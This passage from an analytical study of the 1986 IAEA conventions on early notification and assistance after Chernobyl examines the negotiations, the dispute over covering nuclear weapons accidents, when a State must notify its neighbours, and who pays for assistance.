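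Public opinion further discouraged a veto. The experts negotiated in private, and van Gorkom reminded them at the end that access to the texts was restricted until the Board received them. So the public could not follow the arguments over individual clauses, but it would have noticed a failure less than four months after the accident. The US expert said it would be irresponsible not to compromise.

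Some countries' vetoes carried more weight than others. The Notification Convention would have lost a great deal without the United States or the Soviet Union, but little if a small country without reactors had stayed out. A threat to block was also less credible from a delegation that plainly preferred a weak treaty to none. The American position was stronger because the United States had security reasons for resisting wider coverage and said it would notify other countries voluntarily in any case. Even so, the pressure on it had some effect. Until the day before the final session, the US expert had instructions to oppose any explicit or implicit reference to activities associated with nuclear weapons, but his government changed them in time for him to accept the new article. Iran's threat may have helped, since Iran was among the delegations that asked van Gorkom to try again.

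This way of working has drawbacks. Austria's expert said that the compromise was at "a comparatively low level" and somewhat disappointing, and most of the 36 statements contain some regret about what the experts left out. The experts also deferred problems they could not solve. In his summing-up, van Gorkom listed several proposals for possible further study, including those on the threshold for notification and on nuclear installations near borders. He called standard terminology and measurements a high priority. A majority vote might have produced a more demanding text, but the States whose accidents other countries most wanted to hear about might not have joined.

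### The August review of the accident

Ten days after the treaty drafters finished, more than 500 nuclear experts gathered in Vienna to hear what had happened at Chernobyl. When Blix visited in early May, the Soviet authorities had told him they were ready to supply information for such a review. The leaders at the Tokyo summit had also asked the Soviet Union to take part.

The organisers kept the review separate from any negotiation. According to a British participant's account, *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting*, Blix told the experts in his opening speech that nobody would ask them to endorse resolutions. The Secretariat and its advisory group of safety experts would write a factual report for the Board the following week. This meant the Soviet experts could explain the accident to other engineers without having to defend their government against a draft condemnation.

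Blix later called their report comprehensive and "very frank". At the special session, the British delegate said that the Soviet Union had supplied the facts rather than hiding them out of national pride, and had admitted mistakes in design, operation and management. He thought this improved the prospects for international agreements on safety. West Germany thanked the Soviet Union for its frankness. According to the IAEA's record, Hungary's delegate said that any interested State could now use experience gained "at such a high price". Blix used the findings to correct early reports that several thousand people had died.

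The United States was less generous. Its delegate found the technical work highly constructive, but said that the special session would have been unnecessary if one country had not failed to meet its international responsibilities. He said the Soviet Union still had to answer questions on subjects including design, instrumentation, training and containment. Austria's foreign minister concluded from the review that no technology or human conduct could be perfect enough to rule out another accident.

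The experts had agreed on the treaties by 15 August, before the review, so Soviet openness there cannot explain their agreement. The earlier promise of openness might have helped a little, because the Soviet Union had agreed to account for the accident in a separate forum and the July meeting could concentrate on future accidents. In another sign of easier relations, a joint US-Soviet committee on the peaceful uses of atomic energy met that month for the first time in eight years.

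The review had a clearer effect on the mood in September. Delegates who arrived to adopt a treaty on sharing information had just seen the Soviet Union share a great deal of it, though four months late. They referred the review's technical recommendations back to the Board, asking it in the IAEA's final document to take them into account when it next considered the Agency's safety programme.

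## The dispute over nuclear weapons accidents

The argument over scope that van Gorkom settled on the last day was mainly about whether a State must warn its neighbours when a nuclear warhead burns or a weapons test leaks. Many delegations wanted "full scope", meaning the convention would cover every nuclear accident with effects abroad, including weapons accidents and fallout from tests. The United States wanted the convention to cover a list of facilities that left out weapons. A treaty on AI accidents would probably raise the same question about military systems.

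### What Article 1 covers

Article 1 of the convention ended up as a list. In the text that the IAEA sent to the special session, it has six entries:

- any nuclear reactor, "wherever located";
- any nuclear fuel-cycle facility;
- any facility for managing radioactive waste;
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuels or radioactive wastes;
- making, using, storing, moving and disposing of radioisotopes for farming, industry, medicine and related research;
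- the use of radioisotopes to generate power in space objects.

The list does not distinguish between civil and military reactors. Its first entry covers reactors that make plutonium for bombs and reactors that power submarines. The Netherlands' expert thought that the article also covered a reactor in orbit, although international law sets no clear boundary between air space and outer space. Austria's expert said that the convention "expressly" included all military nuclear facilities and activities except weapons and weapons tests. "Expressly" is a little too strong, because the word "military" does not appear in Article 1, but nobody at the closing session disputed his reading. The US expert had similarly reported wide support for covering all reactors and fuel-cycle plants, whatever their location or use. Switzerland's expert said that this was the first time a multilateral agreement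 had covered military nuclear facilities.

The list in Article 1 does not include weapons tests or warheads, whether in a bunker, on a lorry or aboard an aircraft. Its entry on radioisotopes covers only the civil purposes it names. If a nuclear-armed submarine has a reactor fire that might send a significant release into another country, its government must report it. Article 1 does not apply to a fire among the submarine's warheads, even if that fire might cause such a release.

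### The case for full scope

In the last week of the meeting, experts from Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed an Article 1 with no list of covered activities. Their text would have applied to any nuclear accident or radiological emergency on a State's territory, or in any activity under its control, if it caused a release that could matter for radiological safety in another State. It also covered releases into areas beyond the State's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. The text did not mention weapons, but it covered accidents involving them because it made no exclusions.

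Iran's own text applied to any nuclear incident in any facility or activity, "including nuclear weapons or nuclear weapon tests". Iran also wanted the preambles of both conventions to express regret over the spread of nuclear arsenals and the continuing releases from tests. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1987), Iran's delegate presented the seven-State text as a concession to the nuclear-weapon States, because it covered weapons without openly mentioning them.

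The simplest argument for full scope is that the source of fallout matters little to the country that receives it. Radioactive iodine gets into milk in the same way whether it comes from a reactor or a bomb test. Austria's expert said that a public facing the effects of an accident would have only minor interest in its source. China's expert argued that countries should be notified of any accident likely to have radiological consequences across a border, so that they could take protective measures early.

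Australia's expert argued that the conventions merely built on existing legal principles, and that leaving out any mention of those principles did not weaken them. One was Principle 21 of the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, which makes States responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other States. He also thought that customary international law already contained a duty to notify. If he was right, a government that hides a weapons accident with serious effects abroad may be breaking the law regardless of Article 1.

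India's expert responded to the claim that weapons accidents were very unlikely because the safety precautions were foolproof. If that were true, he said, there was no reason to exclude weapons accidents, since the nuclear-weapon States would have virtually nothing to report. He also rejected the argument from national security. He said that nobody wanted to breach any country's security, and that other countries needed only immediate notification of an accident, whatever its source, so that they could protect their people.

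The number of delegations that wanted wider coverage is hard to determine. Australia's expert said that most had favoured the broadest possible coverage at the start, while the US expert said that "many - although not a large majority" had supported some wider coverage. Of the 36 experts who made closing statements, at least 18 said they would have preferred wider coverage or regretted the lack of a duty to report weapons accidents. Another 26 delegations made no closing statement, so this count is consistent with both accounts.

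### The case against

The US expert argued that a treaty should concentrate on the facilities that clearly posed the greatest risk to health and the environment, namely reactors and fuel-cycle plants. He conceded that universal coverage had some appeal. But his government did not believe, "from a factual and technical point of view", that weapons accidents or tests were hazardous enough to the public to need the convention's detailed undertakings. He said the United States would still notify other countries voluntarily, as a matter of national policy, of all accidents that had or might have effects across a border.

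This argument is fairly strong for warheads, which contain far less radioactive material than the core of a power reactor. In 1966 a US bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain, and two of its hydrogen bombs scattered plutonium, causing serious but local contamination. The argument is weaker for tests, because fallout from atmospheric tests had been crossing borders for decades. Atmospheric tests had stopped by 1986, but underground tests could still leak.

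The expert had also cited national security reasons earlier in the meeting. The closing record does not repeat them, but it is easy to guess what they might have been. Article 5 lists the location of the accident and the composition of the release among the information to be reported. For a warhead, these details could reveal where a government keeps its weapons and perhaps something about their design. A duty to report would also have been hard to reconcile with the United States' long-standing policy of neither confirming nor denying that nuclear weapons were at any particular place.

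India's argument is a better reply to the point about hazard than to the point about security. If weapons accidents are rare, a duty to report them would rarely apply, but a government may still refuse to promise in advance to disclose a weapon's location when an accident does happen. India said it was asking only for immediate notification, which would reveal less. But the seven-State text would have applied the whole convention to weapons accidents, including the list of details in Article 5.

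A broad duty with an exception for military secrets might have met both concerns. France already had agreements of this kind with Switzerland and West Germany. Its expert told the closing session that he would have preferred the convention to cover all accidents. He added that, in his government's view, States implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger their national security. None of the five proposals on scope that van Gorkom sent to the Board contained such an exception. Drafters might have found it hard to write one that still left a useful duty, because the government with the secret would also decide when the exception applied.

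### Which nuclear-weapon States resisted

Australia's expert said that three of the five nuclear-weapon States had favoured the broadest possible coverage at the start of the negotiations and two had not. He did not name the two. Iran's expert also said that two countries had blocked full coverage, and in September Iran's delegate identified them as the United States and the Soviet Union.

The American position is certain, because the United States' expert described his own instructions. The evidence for the Soviet Union is Iran's statement and a process of elimination. France sponsored the seven-State text and China's expert said he had consistently advocated full scope, so the only other candidate is Britain. Britain's position was rather close to the American one. Its expert said that an optional clause on other accidents was "fully in line" with the views she had often put forward, and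 that Britain intended to notify others of accidents with nuclear weapons. But Iran had no obvious reason to name the Soviet Union and spare Britain, so its account is probably correct.

Iran's delegate added that the Soviet Union later changed its position while the United States remained uncompromising, but he did not say when or why the Soviet position changed. The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests and kept extending the suspension, so a duty to report tests would have burdened it less than the United States, which was still testing. This may be why the Soviet Union changed its position first, though its expert never gave that reason at the closing session.

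### The drafts of 13 and 14 August

With two days left, supporters of full scope tried less direct wording. On 13 August Mexico's expert proposed keeping the list of facilities and adding a paragraph in which the parties would, for all other accidents, "agree not to act in a manner contrary to the objectives and purposes" of the convention. India's expert described the same wording as his delegation's alternative, with support from Argentina, France, Iran, Iraq, Mexico, Spain and Turkey.

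The Mexican paragraph would have implied a duty to report nuclear weapons accidents, although it mentioned neither weapons nor notification. The convention's purpose is to get information to other countries early enough for them to limit the harm, so a State that kept quiet about a burning warhead would arguably have acted against that purpose. The US expert still had instructions to oppose implicit as well as explicit references to weapons.

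On 14 August Spain's expert proposed an article in two parts. The convention would apply to accidents involving a State's facilities or activities, and also to any other accident that a State notified "as it deems appropriate". He later explained that Spain had first wanted full scope and had then offered this text, which left the nuclear powers some discretion. Austria's expert said he basically agreed with the ideas behind it. Under the Spanish text, unlike the final compromise, an accident that a State chose to report would have come within the scope of the convention, so the duty to supply further details might then have applied.

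Neither draft settled the question, but the nuclear-weapon States were already moving towards voluntary notification. That day, China's expert said his government was prepared to notify others of accidents caused by nuclear weapons, and the US government was changing its instructions.

The next day van Gorkom's private consultations produced Article 3. It is a single sentence, under which States Parties "may notify" nuclear accidents that Article 1 does not cover, to minimise the radiological consequences. The US expert said that his government had carefully examined the exact wording before authorising him to accept it, and he called the result a major concession. Article 3 keeps the discretion in Spain's draft but puts it in a separate article, leaving the list in Article 1 unchanged.

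### How an optional clause settled the dispute

Article 3 changes very little legally, because governments do not need a treaty to warn their neighbours. It does not specify whom to notify, how quickly or with what information, and the convention's other duties do not clearly apply to notifications made under it. The IAEA's duty to pass on notifications and the Article 5 requirement to provide details both depend on Article 2, which covers only accidents on the list. A government could therefore send a one-line message about a weapons accident to a single neighbour and still be acting within Article 3.

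The clause was nevertheless useful to both sides. The United States took on no new duty, kept the word "weapons" out of the text, and could point to its existing policy of voluntary notification. Supporters of full scope could say that the convention recognised other accidents and did not exclude weapons. Luxembourg's expert thought this was how the meeting had reached consensus, although he regretted that the article made notification optional.

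Promises from the nuclear-weapon States gave the clause more weight than its wording alone. As soon as the Soviet and US experts had spoken in support of it, van Gorkom appealed to the nuclear-weapon States to confirm their policies at the special session in September. The experts from China and Britain responded at once. In his summing-up, van Gorkom said he hoped these States would notify others of any nuclear accident with effects across a border, limited only by national security considerations. That limit already allowed for the exception France wanted.

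Iran, like Spain, made its support depend on these promises. Its delegate said openly in September that Iran would go along with the consensus provided that the nuclear-weapon States declared their readiness to report accidents with nuclear weapons and releases from tests. Argentina's delegate said that his government would decide whether those States' statements made up for the gap in the convention. The experts had approved the text in August, but their governments had not yet signed it, so the nuclear-weapon States had a reason to keep their word.

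Governments could also read Article 3 differently. Japan's expert hoped that States would treat it as "a genuine legal obligation", and Iraq's expert thought it ensured notification of all nuclear accidents. The US expert said only that States "might notify". Nobody insisted on choosing between these readings, and the meeting could well have lost its consensus if someone had.

### What the five States declared in September

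All five made their declarations on 24 September, the first day of the special session. The IAEA's record shows that the Soviet, British and US delegates spoke in the morning, and its *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987) shows that the Chinese and French delegates spoke in the afternoon. These records summarise the speeches, so the exact words may have differed.

| State | Position on 15 August | Declaration on 24 September | Limits of the declaration |
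|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Prepared to report accidents with nuclear weapons or nuclear explosions that could have significant radiological effects on other States | Prepared to notify all nuclear accidents that create a danger of a release across a border | Does not name weapons or explosions |
| Britain | Intends to report accidents with nuclear weapons | Intends to inform the IAEA and States liable to be affected of an accident at its military installations | May not cover a weapon in transit |
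| United States | Would voluntarily report all accidents that had or might have effects across a border | Would voluntarily notify any other nuclear accident that had or might have radiological effects across a border | Promises notification, but no further information |
| China | Prepared to report accidents caused by nuclear weapons | Would voluntarily notify other nuclear accidents that might have radiological effects across a border | Does not name weapons |
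| France | Would have preferred full scope; States may withhold information for reasons of national security | Plans to give appropriate information on other accidents likely to have significant effects across a border | Repeats the conditions stated on 15 August |

The British declaration is the only one that refers to anything military, and it is perhaps also the narrowest. In August Britain's expert spoke of accidents with nuclear weapons, and her delegation promised a more formal statement for September. In September the delegate spoke instead of accidents at military installations. On its face this covers less, because a warhead in a road convoy or aboard an aircraft is not obviously at an installation. He may have intended no difference, since he added that all sectors of the nuclear industry, military and civilian, would carry out their responsibilities.

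In its declaration, the United States promised to notify other countries of any accident on the Article 1 list and to give them all available information that could help limit the consequences, even before it ratified the convention. For any other accident, it promised only to notify them. Its security concerns may well have required this distinction. The delegate also said that the convention would not change US policy, which fits the expert's claim in August that voluntary notification was already the policy.

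France had supported full scope from the beginning, but its declaration has the most explicit escape clause, since the conditions of 15 August include the right to withhold information on national security grounds. The other states may have meant to keep the same right without mentioning it. The US and Chinese wording covers smaller accidents than the French, because it does not require the effects to be significant.

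None of the five declarations mentions weapons tests, although Iran had asked for them to be included and the Soviet expert had referred to nuclear explosions in August. This matters because a planned test is not obviously an accident, even if its fallout crosses a border. Australia's expert had said that "accident" was meant to cover sabotage and terrorist attacks, but a government that wanted to hide a leaking test could still argue that the test had gone as intended.

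It is also doubtful that the declarations are legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held, in Australia's case against France over nuclear tests, that a State's public declaration can bind it if the State intends to be bound. Spain's delegate seems to have hoped for something like this when he said that the declarations should form "a body of doctrine" for interpreting the conventions. But the US and Chinese delegates stressed that they were acting voluntarily, and the Soviet delegate said only that his country was prepared to notify, which suggests that these governments did not intend to create a legal duty.

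Van Gorkom had addressed his appeal only to the recognised nuclear-weapon States. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but did not count as one of them, so the voluntary arrangement placed no duty on it. The full-scope text that India was asking for would have covered India's own activities if it had joined the convention.

Reactions on the second day of the session were mixed. The Polish delegate welcomed the declarations, and the Spanish delegate announced that his country would sign in the belief that the nuclear powers would keep their promises. According to the IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1987), the Egyptian delegate noted the declarations with pleasure, while the Irish delegate still regretted that some nuclear-weapon States could not accept mandatory notification of all accidents. The Belgian delegate called on the five nuclear-weapon States to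 make a declaration they had all made the day before, so he may have been reading from a prepared speech.

### Four verdicts on the bargain

India was the most critical of the omission of weapons accidents. In August its expert said the meeting was being "faint-hearted" and missing a unique opportunity to do the right thing. In September its delegate blamed opposition from the defence services in certain countries, and said there was no real difference between an accident with a weapon and one at a peaceful facility. He accepted the text because the best should not become the enemy of the good, but hoped the omission would be temporary.

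Sweden's expert said that he could accept the lack of a binding duty only "with the greatest reluctance", and that the public would certainly ask about it. But he took some comfort from the nuclear-weapon States' statements, which suggested that they would report such releases in practice. He wanted formal declarations from all of them, which would make the conventions easier for other governments to accept. He added that a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests would be just as necessary even with these declarations.

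Japan had sponsored the full-scope text with India but was much more positive than India about the result. Its expert said that everyone had to give something up in such a compromise, sometimes principles and sometimes real interests, and that in return they gained a convention all countries could join. In September its delegate recalled that Japan was the only country to have suffered atomic bombing, but he did not complain about the convention's scope.

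Australia's expert emphasized what Article 1 included. He said it would be unique for a multilateral treaty to impose legal obligations covering both civil and military facilities, and he praised the two reluctant nuclear-weapon States for moving so far. But he thought anything less would have been indefensible, since the conventions built on duties that States already had. He expected the declarations to complement the optional wording of Article 3.

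Australia is right that Article 1 was a large gain. It would require the United States and the Soviet Union, if they joined, to report serious accidents at the reactors that produced their plutonium and powered their submarines. India is right about Article 3, which let governments choose whether to report accidents with the weapons themselves. Supporters of full scope might have got more by holding out, because the United States changed its position under pressure on the last full day of talks. But it accepted only a clause that imposed no duty, and a convention without the United States would not have bound it to report accidents at its military reactors either.

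## The dispute over when a State must notify

Accidents at power reactors are on the Article 1 list, but a government must report one only if it also meets certain conditions about the release and its effects abroad. Together these conditions form the convention's trigger, which drew fewer complaints than the gap on weapons accidents. Of the 36 experts who made closing statements, seven (from Austria, Canada, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Switzerland) found the trigger too vague or too dependent on one government's judgement. But it applies to every accident at a civil reactor, the kind that had brought the experts to Vienna.

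### Three conditions and who judges them

An accident at a listed facility must meet three conditions at once:

- A release of radioactive material is occurring or is likely to occur.
- The accident has caused, or may cause, an "international transboundary release", in which the material reaches another State.
- That release "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The conditions require different degrees of certainty. A release must be at least likely, but it only has to be one that may cross a border and could matter there. A government that read "may" and "could" literally would report almost any serious reactor accident within reach of a border.

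The convention doesn't define "transboundary" or "radiological safety significance". According to the IAEA's record of the closing session, Australia's expert said that there seemed to be no common understanding of how "transboundary" applied, and that States would have to work out its meaning in practice. He urged them to read both terms broadly and to presume in favour of notifying. Iran's delegate pointed out in September that contamination could also reach other countries through exported goods and food, a route that Article 1 does not obviously cover.

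The government of the State with the accident applies these tests. The Dutch expert said that Article 1 left two questions to its discretion "in the first instance": what counts as significant, and how likely it is that another State will be affected. According to the IAEA's record of the special session, Italy's delegate went further and said the duty would depend on that State's "exclusive judgement". The Dutch wording is legally more accurate, because another party can dispute the judgement afterwards. But this would come far too late to protect anyone, because Article 11 requires the two States to consult first and lets either go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if they have not settled the matter within a year.

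That government has to make some judgement, since in the first hours only it and the plant's operators know the reactor's condition. The main disagreement was over what it should have to judge. Article 1 makes the duty to notify depend on a forecast of effects abroad, but several delegations wanted it to depend on something easier to check.

### What counted as significant in 1986

After Chernobyl, governments judged the same kind of contamination very differently. Iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine, passes from grass to cows to milk and collects in the thyroid gland, which makes it especially dangerous to children. In 1986 European limits for it in milk ranged from 20 to 2,000 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per litre. The limit of 20 applied in the West German state of Hesse, although the federal government's radiation advisers had recommended 500.

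Suppose forecasters expect a release to raise the iodine in a neighbouring country's milk to 400 becquerels per litre, which is twenty times the strictest limit and a fifth of the most permissive one. A government whose limit was 2,000 could honestly conclude that the release had no safety significance, while its neighbour was taking milk off the market. The words "for another State" suggest that the neighbour's standards ought to count, but the notifying government may not know them. Milk limits are only a rough proxy for what the drafters meant by significance, but a hundredfold range leaves much room for disagreement.

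Switzerland's expert made a similar point at the closing session. He said that European countries had interpreted the same International Commission on Radiological Protection principles and limits very differently after Chernobyl, and would probably do the same with "radiological safety significance". He wanted the Board to have the IAEA and the World Health Organization define the term concretely and uniformly. Canada's expert also asked the Board to clarify it, and Austria's wanted a definition that was consistent worldwide. In September the Soviet Union proposed international standards for contamination levels after an accident, according to the IAEA's record. The treaty drafters could hardly have agreed on such levels in four weeks, given how much their countries' health authorities disagreed.

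### Proposals for a firmer trigger

The IAEA's 1985 guidelines contained a practical test as well as a general standard much like Article 1. An operator's emergency plan sorts abnormal conditions into categories, some of which require the operator to alert the authorities outside the plant. Those authorities also draw emergency planning zones, the areas around the plant where they prepare protective measures in advance. Under paragraph 3.3, a State should notify its neighbour "forthwith" when the operator has alerted the outside authorities and the zones extend across the border. Anyone with the plan and a map could check both conditions in minutes. Such notices were expected normally to go out before contamination reached the levels at which people need protection.

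Paragraph 3.3 is weak because it works only at short range, so it would not have helped Sweden in April 1986. It suited Luxembourg, which had a large French plant nine kilometres from its border and more than two-thirds of its people living within 30 kilometres of the plant.

Early in the expert meeting, Italy proposed a different rule that would have required a State to report any accident that caused a significant release, whether or not the effects crossed a border. Italy's delegate later described the rule as covering releases that created an emergency outside the plant, "independently of any other evaluation". A government would still have had to decide what was significant, but it could have based that decision on measurements in its own territory.

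On 14 August Austria, Italy and Switzerland offered a compromise under which a State's use of emergency measures to protect its own population would be one of the events that triggered the duty to notify. The sponsors joined the conditions with "or", so on a literal reading any release, however small, would have been enough. They also left out the list of facilities, so their text would have covered weapons accidents, and the United States could not have accepted it whatever its trigger. But the Swiss expert's explanation shows that he wanted notification of any accident that had led a State to protect its own people.

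This rule is appealing because everyone, including the government, knows for certain whether the government has told people to stay indoors. The Swiss expert said that countries exposed to "the vagaries of the weather" would gain time to mobilise their monitoring and warning systems, and that governments could counter misleading press reports. He thought the State where the accident happened would also benefit, because it could make arrangements to protect its tourism and trade. Italy's expert added that people and organisations behave unpredictably in emergencies. He thought the duty to notify should last until it was clear that the accident would not affect other States.

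Chernobyl would have met the conditions of Article 1 on the first day, because the core was burning in the open air. A rule based on protective measures would have made the duty to notify harder to deny, because Soviet authorities began evacuating Pripyat, the town beside the plant, on the afternoon of 27 April. That was almost a day before the alarms at Forsmark.

The Dutch expert believed that Article 1 already contained such a rule. He argued that an accident that would set off an extensive response outside the plant under the State's own regulations was important enough to count as one with possible significant effects for other States. He would have preferred to make the rule explicit, but the discussions satisfied him that the text included it as an "implicit understanding".

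There is reason to doubt that this understanding was widely shared. No other expert endorsed it in the closing session. Italy's expert refused to join a consensus on Article 1 because he read it as requiring effects across a border that were also significant there, and Switzerland's expert also took the text to omit domestic protective measures. A court might give the Dutch statement some weight as evidence of what the drafters meant, but it could not treat one delegation's view as an agreement among 62.

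### The case for leaving it to the State concerned

Some delegations had objected that the text of 14 August fell outside the Board's mandate, which covered accidents that could have effects across borders. That objection would fit Italy's first text, which applied even to accidents with no such effects. It is weaker against the compromise, because an accident serious enough to keep people indoors could often affect other countries.

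The US expert defended Article 1 because it made responsibility for reporting "unambiguous", whereas vague or multiple responsibilities could cause confusion or controversy in a crisis. The duty fell on the State that would know most about the accident and how it was developing. That knowledge is a good reason to have the State do the reporting, but a weaker reason to let it decide whether there is anything to report.

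Other arguments against a trigger based on protective measures do not appear in the closing record. If an order to shelter automatically led to an international alert, a government that feared the publicity might delay the order, and its own people would suffer. Governments also differ in how readily they take such measures, so the disagreement over milk limits would partly reappear. A cautious government would report often, while one that was slow to protect its own people would also be slow to warn other countries. The Soviet authorities, for example, waited about a day and a half before they evacuated Pripyat. In a very large country, many accidents could require people near the plant to shelter without posing any threat abroad.

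The last of these objections seems the least serious, because an unnecessary notice does little harm, while failing to notify may do a great deal. The risk of delayed sheltering is more troubling, and the sponsors do not seem to have answered it.

### One accident under each rule

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A reactor stands 120 kilometres from a border, and the wind is blowing inland. The reactor's emergency planning zones extend 80 kilometres, the distance the United States uses for protecting food supplies.

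At 06:00 the reactor loses cooling, and the operators think a release is possible but not yet likely. At 07:00 they alert the local authorities, as their plan requires. By 08:00 a release has become likely, and the government orders everyone within 10 kilometres to shelter indoors. A significant release begins at 09:00. At 20:00 forecasters predict the wind will turn towards the border overnight.

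| Rule | When notice is due | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 guidelines, paragraph 3.1 | 06:00, on a broad reading | A potential release might cross the border and could be significant |
| 1985 guidelines, paragraph 3.3 | Never | The planning zones stop short of the border |
| Italy's first text | 09:00 | A significant release has begun |
| Austrian, Italian and Swiss text | 08:00 | The government has ordered sheltering |
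| Article 1, Dutch reading | 08:00 | The response at home implies possible significance abroad |
| Article 1, Australian presumption | 08:00 | A release is likely, and the wind may turn |
| Article 1, narrow reading | 20:00, or never if the wind holds | Until the forecast changes, the government expects nothing to cross the border |

Article 1 thus allows a reluctant government to notify its neighbour twelve hours later than a willing one would. At 20 kilometres an hour, the wind would carry the material to the border in six hours. A neighbour notified at 20:00 might still have time to act, but it would have lost a working day for setting up monitoring and deciding what to tell farmers. Even at 20:00, the government could argue that contamination 120 kilometres away would be too slight to matter.

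The seven-State text on full scope would have given the same results as Article 1, because it changed which accidents counted but kept nearly the same conditions for reporting them.

Paragraph 3.3, perhaps the easiest rule to apply, would not require notice in this case. If the plant had stood 10 kilometres from the border, the rule would have required notice at 07:00, an hour before the sheltering order. A convention could have used planning zones for nearby States and protective measures for distant ones, but none of the five proposals that van Gorkom sent to the Board combined the two.

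### Measurements, confidentiality and location

After the first notice, the State with the accident must update, at appropriate intervals, the details it gives under Article 5. Under Article 6 it must also respond promptly to an affected party's requests for more information or consultations, "as far as is reasonably practicable". But Article 6 applies only to a State that is already providing information. A country that detects fallout and suspects a neighbour that has reported nothing has no right to an answer under Article 6, so the article would not have helped Sweden when Soviet officials were denying that anything was wrong.

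The drafters also dropped an article that would have required affected States to send the IAEA their own contamination measurements, so that it could pass them on to others in the path of the release. Argentina's expert called this article vital and said it had been dropped because of a legal argument about overlapping information from two sources on the same accident. That concern resembles the American preference for a single responsible State, but it is hard to reconcile with events in April, when the first information came from the countries under the plume. In September Finland's delegate said that protecting neighbouring populations required a system that went beyond the draft and provided continuous information on releases and on contamination in the affected countries. According to the IAEA's record, he hoped to build one with the World Meteorological Organization.

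Argentina's expert found a smaller gap in Article 4. The IAEA must alert any State that may be affected by a release, but it must give details only to parties, its own members and relevant international organisations. An affected country that was neither a party nor a member would have to get the details from the State that had the accident.

The confidentiality clause lets the notifying State restrict how others use its information, but does not entitle that State to withhold information. The US expert understood the clause to mean that recipients would protect confidential information in accordance with national law, so protection might vary by country. France claimed that States were implicitly allowed to withhold information for reasons of national security, which went further than the text. This claim was not confined to weapons accidents and could also apply to a military reactor on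 the Article 1 list.

Articles 2 and 5 require the State to report the accident's "exact location where appropriate". This could mean that the State may leave out the location when it thinks giving it would be inappropriate. Canada's expert said his delegation took "where appropriate" to qualify only "exact", so a State could give an approximate location but would always have to give one. The record contains no reply to him. His reading makes better sense of the convention, because forecasters cannot predict where a release will go without knowing roughly where it started. A rough location might be enough for a country 1,000 kilometres away but nearly useless to one 20 kilometres away.

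### Whether later guidance made the trigger firmer

Van Gorkom had left the threshold for further study, but the IAEA was still using the 1986 wording twelve years later. In the IAEA Bulletin (1998), its legal adviser and a colleague in its safety department restated the trigger for notification without defining "significance". By then the Agency had written manuals on managing information in an emergency and opened an emergency response centre, which began formal operation in 1989. These improved what happened after a notification but did not change how a State decided whether to notify.

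Australia's expert had expected practice to clarify when a State must notify, but no State had formally invoked the convention by 1998. The Soviet Union came close in 1988, when the satellite Cosmos 1900 was at risk of falling to Earth and Moscow told the Agency that it would invoke the convention if necessary. After an incident at the Sosnovyi Bor plant near St Petersburg in 1991, the Agency's centre collected and assessed the available data and passed them to governments and the press.

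The IAEA's 2002 safety requirements went somewhat further, calling for notice of a "transnational emergency", which could include a general emergency at a plant that might cause a significant release across a border. Operators declare a general emergency, the most serious class in their plans, using criteria set in advance, so this part of the test is firmer than anything in Article 1. But somebody still has to judge whether a significant release might cross a border, and the requirements did not amend the convention.

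The European Community adopted a much firmer rule for its members in December 1987. Under Council Decision 87/600/Euratom, a member State that decides to take widespread measures to protect its public because of an accident with a significant release must notify the other members that may be affected. Members that receive such a notice must report the radioactivity they measure. Italy thus got most of what it had failed to get from 62 countries, though only among the Community's twelve members.

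## Who pays and who is liable when help is sent

The experts had less trouble with the Assistance Convention than with the Notification Convention. On the last day of the meeting, Australia's expert considered it settled and needing only the special session's approval. It is not limited to listed facilities or to accidents with effects abroad, so Egypt's expert understood it to be broader than the Notification Convention. On his reading, a State could ask for help after a fire among nuclear warheads, although it would have no duty to notify anyone of the fire. Most complaints about the Assistance Convention concerned money and legal risk.

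### How a request works

Under Article 2 of the IAEA text, a State that asks for help must specify what it needs. If it can't, perhaps because nobody yet knows how bad the damage is, it works this out with the helper.

A State that receives a request for assistance must reply promptly but is free to refuse. The IAEA's 1984 guidelines had a sentence on this freedom to refuse. The convention has no such sentence, but nobody at the closing session suggested that the duty to reply was a duty to help. The US expert described the convention as a framework in which each State decides whether to request, offer or receive assistance.

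Article 2 also requires some preparation, which is unusual in these two treaties. Within the limits of their capabilities, States must tell the IAEA which experts, equipment and materials they could send abroad, and on what financial terms. The Agency can then pass a request to governments likely to have what is needed, and coordinate the help if the requesting State asks it to. The Agency contributes only resources already allocated for the purpose. Belgium's expert said the conventions should not require any more money for the Agency, and the US and Brazilian experts were pleased that they did not.

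The requesting State directs the work on its territory, but the helper consults that State and then names someone to keep immediate charge of the helper's people and equipment. The requesting State must protect the team and, as far as it can, provide local facilities.

### The bill

Help after a nuclear accident can be expensive. The technical annex to the 1984 guidelines warned that work at a damaged plant might need outside experts and equipment for many months. Its examples of equipment ranged from hand-held radiation detectors to aircraft and robots.

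Under Article 7, the helper may offer its assistance free. In deciding whether to do so, it must take into account the nature of the accident, where the accident began, the needs of developing countries and the particular needs of countries without nuclear facilities. If the assistance is not free, the requesting State must promptly reimburse the helper for its services and related expenses. The helper may waive or postpone reimbursement at any time.

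These rules favour the helper. A rich government could consider a poor country's needs, as Article 7 requires, and still charge it in full. Egypt tried to strengthen this requirement when it ratified in 1988, declaring that it read Article 7 to mean that developing countries' needs would be "taken specially into account". Article 7 also covers "all expenses in connection with the assistance", whereas the 1984 guidelines had limited reimbursement to reasonable costs.

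Article 7 doesn't make clear what happens if a team sets off before anyone has mentioned money. The US expert said that his government would offer help subject to reimbursement but would consider waiving it. In 1988 the United States settled the question for its own help by declaring that reimbursement was among its terms unless it explicitly specified otherwise.

Luxembourg's expert had a more basic objection. According to the IAEA's record, he argued that whoever was responsible for the contamination should pay for both the damage and the help. He found it unacceptable that a State could cause an accident, agree to help another State affected by it, and then charge that State for the help. Luxembourg had good reason to consider such a case, because a large French plant was just across its border. If an accident there contaminated Luxembourg, and Luxembourg asked France for monitoring teams,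 France could charge Luxembourg for them.

Article 7 only partly answers this objection. France would have to consider where the accident began, but it could still charge Luxembourg. Luxembourg might recover the money later if another treaty or a national law made France liable, because Article 10(3) leaves such claims open.

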